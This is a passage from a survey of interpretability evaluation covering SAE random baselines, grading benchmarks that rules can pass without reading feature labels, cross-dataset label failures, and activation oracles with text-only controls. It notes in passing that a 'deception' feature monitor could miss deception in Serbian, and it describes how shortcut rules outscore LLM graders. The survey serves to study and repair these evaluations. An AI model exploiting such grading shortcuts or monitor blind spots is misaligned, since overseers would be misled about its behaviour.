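Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that had a random part:

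- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns normally.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so the SAE can learn only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder may move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

In their main comparison, the frozen versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. A causal edit succeeds if it changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The editing score is the average of the success in changing the target fact and the success in leaving the others unchanged.

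However, these figures don't belong to a single frozen SAE. For the BatchTopK design on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the full results were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. The frozen decoder was much worse than a trained SAE at editing, and no frozen version matched the trained SAE on everything.

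Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. Each version had only three training runs, so a difference that isn't significant may still be real. Training the whole SAE therefore usually helps, but often by less than someone would expect if the scores measured whether the SAE had discovered real features.

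The editing results also need a baseline. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail on the target and leave everything else alone. On Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.53. One frozen SAE that explained none of the variance and was at chance in probing scored 0.49. A near tie at this level shows that editing worked badly with both kinds of SAE, so it isn't evidence that random features are as good as learned ones. Layer 12 of Gemma is a better test, because editing with trained SAEs clearly succeeded there.

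The soft-frozen decoder did match them on that layer, but it is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. An activation in this model has 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can move a long way towards a real one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting point having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is practically zero, but an SAE may not need such a close match to do well.

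A stricter limit made surprisingly little difference, which counts in their favour. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 lowers the most a feature could gain in this way from 0.6 to about 0.31, but the probing score was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68.

The interpretability scores depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was fully trained in both versions with a constrained decoder. High scores for those versions therefore don't show that random firing patterns are easy to label. The version with a frozen random encoder is the proper test of that, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, on a task where guessing gives 0.5. That is still a notable number of readable features for a random encoder, but it did much worse than the trained SAE, which averaged 0.90.

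The survey on superposition reports a task where learned directions mattered more. Experimenters edited only a few features to try to control how GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence, and frozen random dictionaries did worse than trained ones. Limiting the number of edits makes it harder to succeed by combining many poorly aligned directions.

### Separating the data from the computation

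In *Position* (June 2026), a paper on what a science of AI would require, Biderman, Khan and colleagues treat the results on random networks as an open problem. A pattern that researchers see in a model's activations may come from the input data, from the way the model processes the data, or from the researchers' own interpretation. The paper recommends testing an interpretation on new kinds of text where the supposed mechanism should still work but shortcuts should fail.

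Suppose a feature labeled "sports shoes" fires on "trainers". An experimenter could test the label by replacing the word with "sneakers", and then by using "trainers" to mean people who coach a team. A feature for shoes should fire only on "sneakers", while a feature for the word should fire only on the coaching sense of "trainers". This test would expose many wrong labels, but it wouldn't rule out random networks by itself, because the label "the word 'trainers'" is true of a random network's feature and would remain true on any new text.

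*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes routinely using random networks as a comparison in a statistical test. The experimenter applies the same explainer to many randomized versions of a model and checks whether the result for the real model stands out. The probability that a trained model outscores all of 19 random versions by luck is 1 in 20. The average scores on the largest Pythia model would probably fail such a test, but the chess results would probably pass.

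The choice of baseline also matters. A network with random weights is easy to beat on any task that requires learning, and beating it shows only that training made some difference. The paper also suggests comparing against partly trained models, which are harder to beat because they have already learned some simple statistics of language.

Another approach is to retrain the SAE from a different random start and check whether a feature reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs.

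Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable features, which recurred in at least 95% of the SAEs, with unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5%. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Removing stable features also harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely those fire. Unlike a label's grade, this removal test measures the features' effect on the model.

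However, a feature that doesn't recur isn't necessarily noise. The unstable features of different SAEs covered much the same region of the activation space, so each SAE may have divided up the same information differently.

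## Feature labels graded on text samples

Feature labels from SAEs trained on random networks can score well, but a grader still needs those labels to predict where the features fire. In some widely used tests, a grader can find the right answers without the labels, using a rule based only on how a program prepared the test items.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined items from several public systems. Most came from Neuronpedia, a website that stores SAE features with their labels and past grading runs. In these runs, language models graded the labels by fuzzing, which means judging whether marked tokens fit the label.

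### One stored test item

The stored items for GPT-2 small are windows of 17 tokens. Where a feature fires, the program cut the window around the strongest activation, so the peak usually falls on the ninth token, the centre. It then marked every token with at least 30% of the peak activation. Where the feature doesn't fire, the program marked random positions, but it reset the random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks are in the same places in every such window.

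Here is an invented pair for a feature with the label "the word 'papers'", counting each word as one token:

| Window | Marked words | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer said that the clerk had the papers ready before noon and then we all left | papers | Yes |
| My sister grows tomatoes behind the house and sells them at market every Saturday in the summer | grows, house, market, the (before "summer") | No |

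A grader is supposed to compare the marked words with the label. But it could get both windows right without using the label or the text, by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked.

Chen tried this centre rule on 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen features. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on windows where the feature fires and the accuracy on windows where it doesn't, so always answering "yes" scores 0.5. The centre rule scored 0.979, while the language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838.

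This comparison is weakened by the fact that Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version the website had used. The main uncertainty is where the marks fell in windows where the feature didn't fire. If they fell at random, the centre rule scores only 0.880. This is about what we should expect, since these windows had 3.6 marks on average and the centre token would be marked about 21% of the time (3.6/17). The rule would then beat the graders in just over half of the runs (523 of 1,001).

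Counting the marks avoids this problem. Windows where the feature fired had 1.9 marks on average. For each feature, the other windows all had the same number of marks, which was usually higher. A rule that ignores where the marks are, and answers "no" for windows with exactly that number and "yes" for the rest, scored 0.969.

The shortcut takes other forms elsewhere. Neuronpedia's newer items for Gemma 2 2B use longer windows in which the peak can be anywhere, and the centre rule scored only 0.552 on them. Counting marks scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the graders, though on only 12 features. The current version of Delphi marks one particular position in every window where the feature doesn't fire, but in only 4.3% of windows where it does. A rule that answers "yes" when this position has no mark scored 0.978. These rules can't be used on SAEBench because its windows have no marks.

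The order of the passages in OpenAI's simulation data for GPT-2 XL provides a shortcut for predicting activations. For each neuron, the files list the five passages that activate it most, followed by random ones. A rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five passages and none elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels. Chen came up with this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it never saw the passages in this order. But the comparison shows how well a grader can score by telling active passages from inactive ones, even if it can't tell which word activates the neuron.

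### The most that the marks can reveal

Chen also proves a limit on the score of any rule that reads only the marks. Let s be what the rule reads, such as the number of marks, and let p₊(s) and p₋(s) be the shares of windows with and without firing that have this value. If the rule answers "yes" with probability g(s), its balanced accuracy is

BA = ½ [Σ g(s) · p₊(s) + 1 − Σ g(s) · p₋(s)] = ½ [1 + Σ g(s) · (p₊(s) − p₋(s))]

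Because g(s) can't go below 0 or above 1, the best rule always answers "yes" where p₊ is larger than p₋ and "no" everywhere else. The last sum then equals the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. This gives

BA ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

Suppose the marks for a feature have this invented distribution:

| Number of marks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
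|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows where the feature fires | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Windows where it doesn't | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The positive differences add up to a TV of 0.95, so no rule that only counts marks can score above ½ (1 + 0.95) = 0.975. A rule that answers "no" when a window has four marks and "yes" otherwise reaches this limit. If half of the windows in the bottom row took their number of marks from the top row's distribution, TV would fall to 0.475 and the limit to about 0.74. If all of them did, the limit would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

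### Did the graders use the shortcut?

A rule can outscore a grader that doesn't follow it. To check whether three of the graders followed the centre rule, Chen looked at the windows where it gives the wrong answer, 16 per grader. In 11 of them the feature fired but the centre had no mark, and the graders correctly answered "yes" to 9 or 10. In the other 5 the centre had a mark but the feature didn't fire, and the graders correctly answered "no" every time. This suggests they weren't following the centre mark, but 16 windows are too few to be sure.

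It is less clear whether the number of marks influenced the graders. They did somewhat better on features where counting marks also worked well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They may have responded to the count, or some features may fire more sharply and be easier to grade by any method.

Chen also did not show that the shortcut changes which features look best. To test this, Chen used Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, to predict the activations of 49 features on the stored windows and on new windows from ordinary web pages. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The stored scores had a weaker correlation, 0.51, with those of a rule that always predicts activity at the centre, so the ranking doesn't seem to come mainly from the shortcut. However, when Chen tried the same test on artificial rankings,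 the test did not detect the shortcut until it made up about 60% of the score, so it could easily miss a smaller effect.

Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored windows to 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The new windows were also longer and contained a different mix of passages, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

A grader trained on such items is more likely to learn their quirks. Chen trained a small model on stored windows and labels to predict where features fire, and it scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. An identical model trained without labels scored 0.438. On the new windows, the score of the model trained with labels fell to 0.193.

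### Repairing the items

Cutting windows at random points removes the position shortcut. On windows Chen cut this way, always predicting activity at the centre scored 0.003, compared with 0.73 on the stored windows. Joining several stored windows into one long passage doesn't help, because the peaks stay at the centres of the pieces.

Chen suggests giving each window where a feature doesn't fire the marks from a randomly chosen window where it does. The marks then have the same distribution in both kinds of window, and the bound limits any rule that reads only the marks to an expected score of 0.5. Chen derived this fix but didn't build or test such items.

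The order of passages matters less if a benchmark splits the simulation score into two parts:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations within passages, and r_b is the correlation between their passage averages. η² is the share of variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predicted activations. Only the r_w term shows whether a grader found the right words.

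Shuffling the labels, so that each feature gets another feature's label, directly tests whether a grader uses them. On the new windows, shuffling lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and the open model Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019, so both clearly needed the right label. Most of Jev's original score, 0.285, came from the part within passages.

The shuffled-label control is still best used on repaired items. A grader could reject every window when the label is plainly wrong, but use the marks to decide doubtful cases when the label seems to fit. Its score would then drop sharply with shuffled labels, even though the marks had helped it with the real ones.

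TypeSafe AI hasn't disclosed how Jev works or what data it learned from. On OpenAI's neurons, two open models of the same kind did no better with the right labels than with shuffled ones. Chen declares no ties to the company and presents Jev only as proof that a grader can pass these checks. The Llama result is lower but is better evidence, because other researchers can examine and rerun that model.

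### One neuron in several text collections

Even a careful grader can test a label only on the passages it receives. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron can appear to respond to different things in different text collections. They searched several collections for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

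Someone who saw only the Quora questions might have labelled this a neuron for song titles, and more Quora questions would probably have confirmed the label. Scoring a label on the same kind of text it was based on can't reveal this mistake.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how a program had chosen each set. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the randomly chosen sets. Across four text collections, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average. But random directions in the activation space produced patterns in 82% of sets, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is special.

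As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose BERT represents each sentence by two numbers, and the neuron is the first of them. Questions about songs sit near (5, 3) and sentences about dated events near (5, −3). Both kinds activate the neuron at about 5, although they are far apart and have little in common. If Quora has only the songs and Wikipedia only the events, the neuron convincingly appears to detect songs in Quora and dated events in Wikipedia. The top sentences within each collection look alike because BERT puts similar sentences close together.

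Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the four collections occupy mostly separate regions, since a simple classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from. The annotations were less reliable. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some patterns may have been imaginary.

The neurons still had some meaning, however. For 1.9% of pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. Labels usually come from a list of ten top sentences, where such trends are hard to see. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test their interpretations on several datasets.

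*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested labels on Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Karne chose features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic or meaning. If the labels are right, these features should also fire on the Serbian translation. The rate at which they failed to fire was up to four times as high on Serbian as on a reworded English sentence, and up to 1.35 times as high on Cyrillic as on the same Serbian words in Latin letters. Someone monitoring a feature labeled "deception" might therefore miss deception in Serbian, and could not tell this from the label.

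The factor of four is probably too high, as Karne acknowledges, because the choice of features favoured English and Russian. The test also used only the last token of each sentence, and a translation may end with a different word. The comparison between alphabets is fairer, since the wording is identical and the selection favoured neither version.

### How much a grade depends on the sample

A label can also be too broad in a way that a small sample rarely exposes. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score uses the five passages that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", so only a random passage with "2001" could reveal the error. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that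 any of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would get a perfect score nearly every time, although half of what it predicts is false.

To look for such errors in real labels, Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of neurons by score. They had a language model list words that fit each label, then checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large text collection for other words that activated the neuron. The neurons fired on 64% of the test cases that fit their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the cases where the neurons fired. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

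Among these 300 labels, the correlation between the original score and the result on the new test was −0.1, though this may be partly because all the scores were already high. Vague wording also makes labels harder to grade. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers a question mark. Huang and colleagues left out test sentences that were ambiguous in this way.

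*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in July 2026, measured how far the grade of the same SAE feature changes when experimenters change one part of the procedure. Its main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in grades that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same grade, and a value near 0 means that a grade says almost nothing about the feature. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for a larger model, Apertus-8B:

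| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording the labels without changing their meaning hardly affected simulation and detection grades, as should be the case. Drawing new passages from the same collection changed the grades drastically. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in grades and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

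The effect of changing the text collection is harder to interpret, because a feature for computer code may deserve a high grade on code and a low one on Wikipedia. But two of the collections, the Pile and C4, were general web text, so specialised features are unlikely to explain why the top ten features under simulation agreed between them less often than chance.

Average scores varied much less. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections. The instability therefore matters most to someone who picks individual features to study or edit, and less to someone who compares averages over many features. Small differences between SAE designs still call for caution, because their size and even their direction varied with the kind of score.

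*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends repeating the grading with several draws before trusting a comparison. If the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts, the results may well not repeat. Comparing the labels' wording can't replace this check, because the labels stayed similar even when their grades changed a lot. The study used one grading model, one layer of each network and at most 267 features per condition, so grades may be more or less stable in other settings.

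### Labels that miss what a feature does

Larger and more varied samples would make a label better at predicting when a feature fires, but they wouldn't show what happens in the model afterwards. Suppose that, as with the two inputs in Janzing and colleagues' example, two numbers in an activation, h1 and h2, are always equal but the output is F = h1. A regression of F on h2 finds a perfect relationship, but raising h2 by 1 while leaving h1 alone doesn't change F.

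*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) separates these two quantities for SAE features. One is the change in output that a regression predicts from the feature's activation. The other is the approximate effect of an actual edit Δ, averaged over prompts:

α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ · ∇F(H)]

H is the activation, and ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to it. In the example, ∇F is (1, 0) and the edit is (0, 1), so α = 0 even though the regression predicts a change of 1. A feature that stands out in observational data may therefore have little effect when someone edits it.

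Huang and colleagues tested the effects of labelled neurons by swapping activations between prompts. They illustrate the idea with "The year after 2023 is", which GPT-2 XL should complete with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. For neurons with number-related labels, the actual tasks were converting units and comparing numbers. Other tasks covered verbs, time expressions and locations. In each case, they chose the neurons with the highest-scoring labels.

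On most tasks, swapping these neurons had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Neurons for numbers did better, but still far worse than neurons that Huang and colleagues chose because their activations closely tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, a fifth of the neurons chosen that way accounted for 80% of the effect.

The failure is partly due to using single neurons as the unit of analysis, since no single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task. But the other method's success shows that data on when neurons fire can help find the ones that matter, and the labels and their scores had lost that information. The comparison isn't quite even, because the other method could use activations from the test sentences.

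Another approach is to label a feature by its effects on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares the usual labels, which are based on the passages that activate a feature most, with two alternatives. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, then lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model processes random texts, then lists the words whose scores change most. A language model then writes a label from each list.

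One of their examples is a feature that activates on sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model wrote more about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a role that a label based on either fact alone would miss.

The researchers tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature according to the label, and the label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and let the model under study write. A judge then saw this text along with texts written with each of two other features amplified instead, and had to pick the one that matched the label, which random guessing would get right a third of the time.

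The usual labels generally did better on the input test, and the alternatives did better on the output test. For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge in the output test picked the right text for 49% of the usual labels, 57% of VocabProj's and 55% of TokenChange's. A benchmark that grades labels only on when features fire would therefore favour the usual labels, even for someone who wanted to steer the model. Labels that combined all three sources generally did best on both tests.

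Neuronpedia lists some features as "dead" because they never fired on its text samples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the new output-based labels and word lists to write prompts for 1,850 of these features, and got 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers to fire. Many of these features therefore only looked dead because of the text Neuronpedia had used. The result doesn't confirm the labels, because the researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature and counted any firing as a success.

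VocabProj doesn't intervene on the model, and its accuracy depends on the layer. According to *From Input to Output* (2026), the words it produces in early layers often just repeat what activated the feature. In late layers they come closer to the feature's effect, while in the middle layers neither these words nor the activating passages reliably indicate that effect. TokenChange measures a real effect, but at an artificially high activation and averaged over random texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines whether a feature has comparable effects in different contexts. If the business feature promotes "war" after "trade" but something else after "price", an average over random texts could hide the difference.

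## Language models that describe another model's activations

A label based on text samples can miss what a feature does on other text. Verbalization avoids such labels by feeding the activations of one model, the target, to a second language model, the verbalizer, which answers questions about them in ordinary language. Someone might ask what the target has inferred about a user, or why it is about to abandon a line of reasoning. But the verbalizer has extensive knowledge of its own, and activations preserve much of the text that produced them. A correct answer may therefore contain only what a reader could have worked out about the target from the same text.

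### How activations get into a prompt

Patchscopes, an early method, needs no training. It inserts the target model's activation at one token into a second model, the verbalizer, while the verbalizer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The verbalizer is often a copy of the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations, then gives it the activations of every token at one layer.

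Activation oracles are verbalizers trained on a wider range of tasks. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the training set has about a million examples. Some ask about the instructions a model received before a conversation, and others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is positive. The largest group asks the oracle to predict the words just before or after a passage from the passage's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the second layer, a program adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that token:

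h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), the program shrinks v to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). This scaling keeps a very large activation from overwhelming the prompt and a very small one from having too little effect.

### Three ways to answer "dollar"

Suppose the target processes a sentence about a trip to the United States, and someone asks the verbalizer, "What is this country's currency?" It could arrive at "dollar" in three ways:

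- From the text: the sentence mentions a price in dollars, and the verbalizer recovers that word from the activations.
- From its own memory: the activations identify only the country, and the verbalizer supplies the currency from what it learned in training.
- From the target's computation: the target retrieved "dollar" as it processed the country's name, and the verbalizer reports it.

Only the last answer contains privileged information, meaning information someone can get from a model's internal states but not from its input. A benchmark that checks for the word "dollar" counts all three answers as correct.

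To tell whether an answer comes from the text, the verbalizer's memory or the target's activations, an experimenter could retrain the target on documents in which the United States uses the krone, leave the verbalizer unchanged and choose a sentence that doesn't mention money. The verbalizer's memory would still give "dollar", so "krone" could come only from the target's activations.

### A comparison that sees only the text

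Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether an existing benchmark needs the activations at all. Its questions, known as feature extraction, each give a subject and a relation, such as "United States" and "currency", and ask for the missing item. For comparison, they gave the question and the original text to an ordinary copy of the model, without any activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which served as both target and verbalizer:

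| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

For a second model, Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61 for LIT, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for text only. Patchscopes did worst even though it got one attempt per layer of the verbalizer and only one had to be right. On the two athlete questions for Llama, LIT was significantly better than the text-only model. Part of that lead may come from LIT's training to answer briefly, since the text-only model could run past the 20-token limit.

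Despite the tie on Llama, LIT did use the activations. It never received the text, so it had to get the country or the athlete from them. But the benchmark can't show whether it got anything else from them.

To test whether the input text alone could explain LIT's scores, Millicent Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstruction. Llama again averaged 0.64. Reconstructions from a single token's activation were much worse, and answers based on them did not fully match Patchscopes' average. The results show that a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the text, but not that LIT works that way.

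Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raise a complication with this comparison in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. If the text-only model is a copy of the target, it computes the same activations when it reads the same text. A tie therefore shows only that reading the target's activations directly was unnecessary, because asking a copy worked just as well. Finding out whose knowledge an answer reflects requires the two models to know different things.

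### When the target and the verbalizer know different things

Millicent Li and colleagues created such a difference with PersonaQA, a set of biographies and interviews about people who don't exist. They trained the target on these texts but not the verbalizer, then asked the verbalizer for each person's country, sport, board game and favourite food, drink and music. In one version, these attributes fit the stereotypes that go with the person's name. Another version shuffles the attributes among the people, and a third uses made-up names and attributes. Averaged over the six attributes, the accuracies for Llama were:

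| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made-up attributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT scored more than twice as high as the text-only model on the first version, which would make it look successful if that were the only test. Its advantage nearly vanished once names no longer gave clues to the answers. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games, which Millicent Li and colleagues attribute to its many attempts and the small number of possible answers. When a verbalizer received activations from the target trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned.

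They also did the reverse, training the verbalizer on the made-up biographies and using a target that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer should then have had no biographical facts to report. LIT nevertheless gave the answer that matched the biographies 27% of the time, and Patchscopes 37%. When the target had been trained on the biographies too, the figures were 24% and 35%. The two experiments weren't designed for a direct comparison, but the verbalizers did no better when the target had been trained on the biographies.

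The zeros for made-up attributes are weaker evidence against the verbalizers, because the facts may not have been in the activations. A model can have learned someone's favourite food without retrieving it every time the name comes up. When Millicent Li and colleagues tried a linear probe on a larger version of the made-up data, its accuracy averaged only 25%, with up to ten possible answers per attribute. The reversed test doesn't have this problem, since the target had never learned the facts.

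A correct answer is evidence that the verbalizer read the target's knowledge only if the answer is not in the text and the verbalizer could not supply it on its own. The test also needs independent evidence that the activations contain the information, because a wrong answer can't be interpreted without it. Millicent Li and colleagues suggest looking for inputs to which the two models give different answers, and checking whether the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations.

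### Activation oracles under these controls

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test. The target model read only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had trained on activations from the original model, before that model learned the biographies. For three open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy given the same activations. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. There were 100 people, and often only three to five shared a given attribute, so always guessing the same answer would be right about 3% to 5% of the time. The oracles therefore seem to get some information from the activations, although those for the open models were usually wrong. They also tested oracles on behaviours and secrets that experimenters had trained into a model.

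Training on nearby words makes oracles good at recovering text, which makes them harder to evaluate. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) addressed this by keeping the words the same and changing the context. They gave Qwen3 32B complete problems and versions with some necessary information missing. They then selected 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning that fit both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received activations from the same phrase in both contexts and had to decide whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both contexts in 53 of the 54 cases, and never correctly named what was missing.

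However, a yes-or-no answer can hide differences in how probable the oracle considers "yes". Bauer and colleagues found that one oracle tended to answer "no" whatever the question. On a test for flattering answers, its accuracy was 50%, but ranking the cases by its probability of "yes" worked well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

In another experiment, Jakkli and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, too little to change its text noticeably. A language model that read the text found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change. In a second experiment, on topics that Chinese models censor, an ordinary copy of Qwen with only the transcript did about as well as the oracle, and sometimes better. The oracle revealed censored information more readily without activations than with them, so its training had apparently loosened the censorship. This case study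 used only three prompts. A later version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

Bauer and colleagues tried to build better oracles and a benchmark that is hard to pass by recovering the text. For training, they had a language model split a target model's reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. One test in their benchmark also uses identical words in different contexts, and they report a significant improvement on it.

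Bauer and colleagues also report a text-only baseline for one task, which asks why a model is about to revise its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation. It matched a model that read the full text when the oracle was given about 20 activations, and did better with 50, scoring 2.10. But in an early experiment, a text-only model with the same training as the oracle performed about as well as the oracle. This comparison is more important, because an oracle might beat an ordinary model simply by having practised the task, but Bauer and colleagues are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. They argue that oracles would still be useful if it held up, for instance for checking whether a particular activation contains some piece of information.

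### Do models explain themselves best?

The evidence so far concerns whether verbalizers can report knowledge stored in another model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to predict the results of experiments on a target model, so the correct answers come from the target itself. They compared explainers that started as copies of the target with explainers that started as different models.

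In activation patching, the target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the experimenter replaces some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the text, the inserted activation and its position, and predicts whether the answer will change and to what. In input ablation, the target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right:

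| Target | Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

Without this training, the models got 3% to 9% right. On both tasks, each target's own copy explained it better than the other model did. Because this was true for both targets, a difference in the models' general ability to explain can't alone account for the result.

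A model's advantage in explaining itself persists without the inserted activations. When Belinda Li and colleagues trained Qwen to explain itself without them, its patching score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than Llama's score for explaining Qwen with them. Llama's score for explaining itself fell from 48.6% to 45.2%, again higher than Qwen's score for explaining Llama with them. The location of the edit partly predicts the correct answer. In the test data for Llama, for example, edits to the original answer option in layers 8 to 15 changed the output in 545 of 573 cases. In input ablation, the explainer never receives an activation, but a copy of the target can answer the question without the hint, much as the target would.

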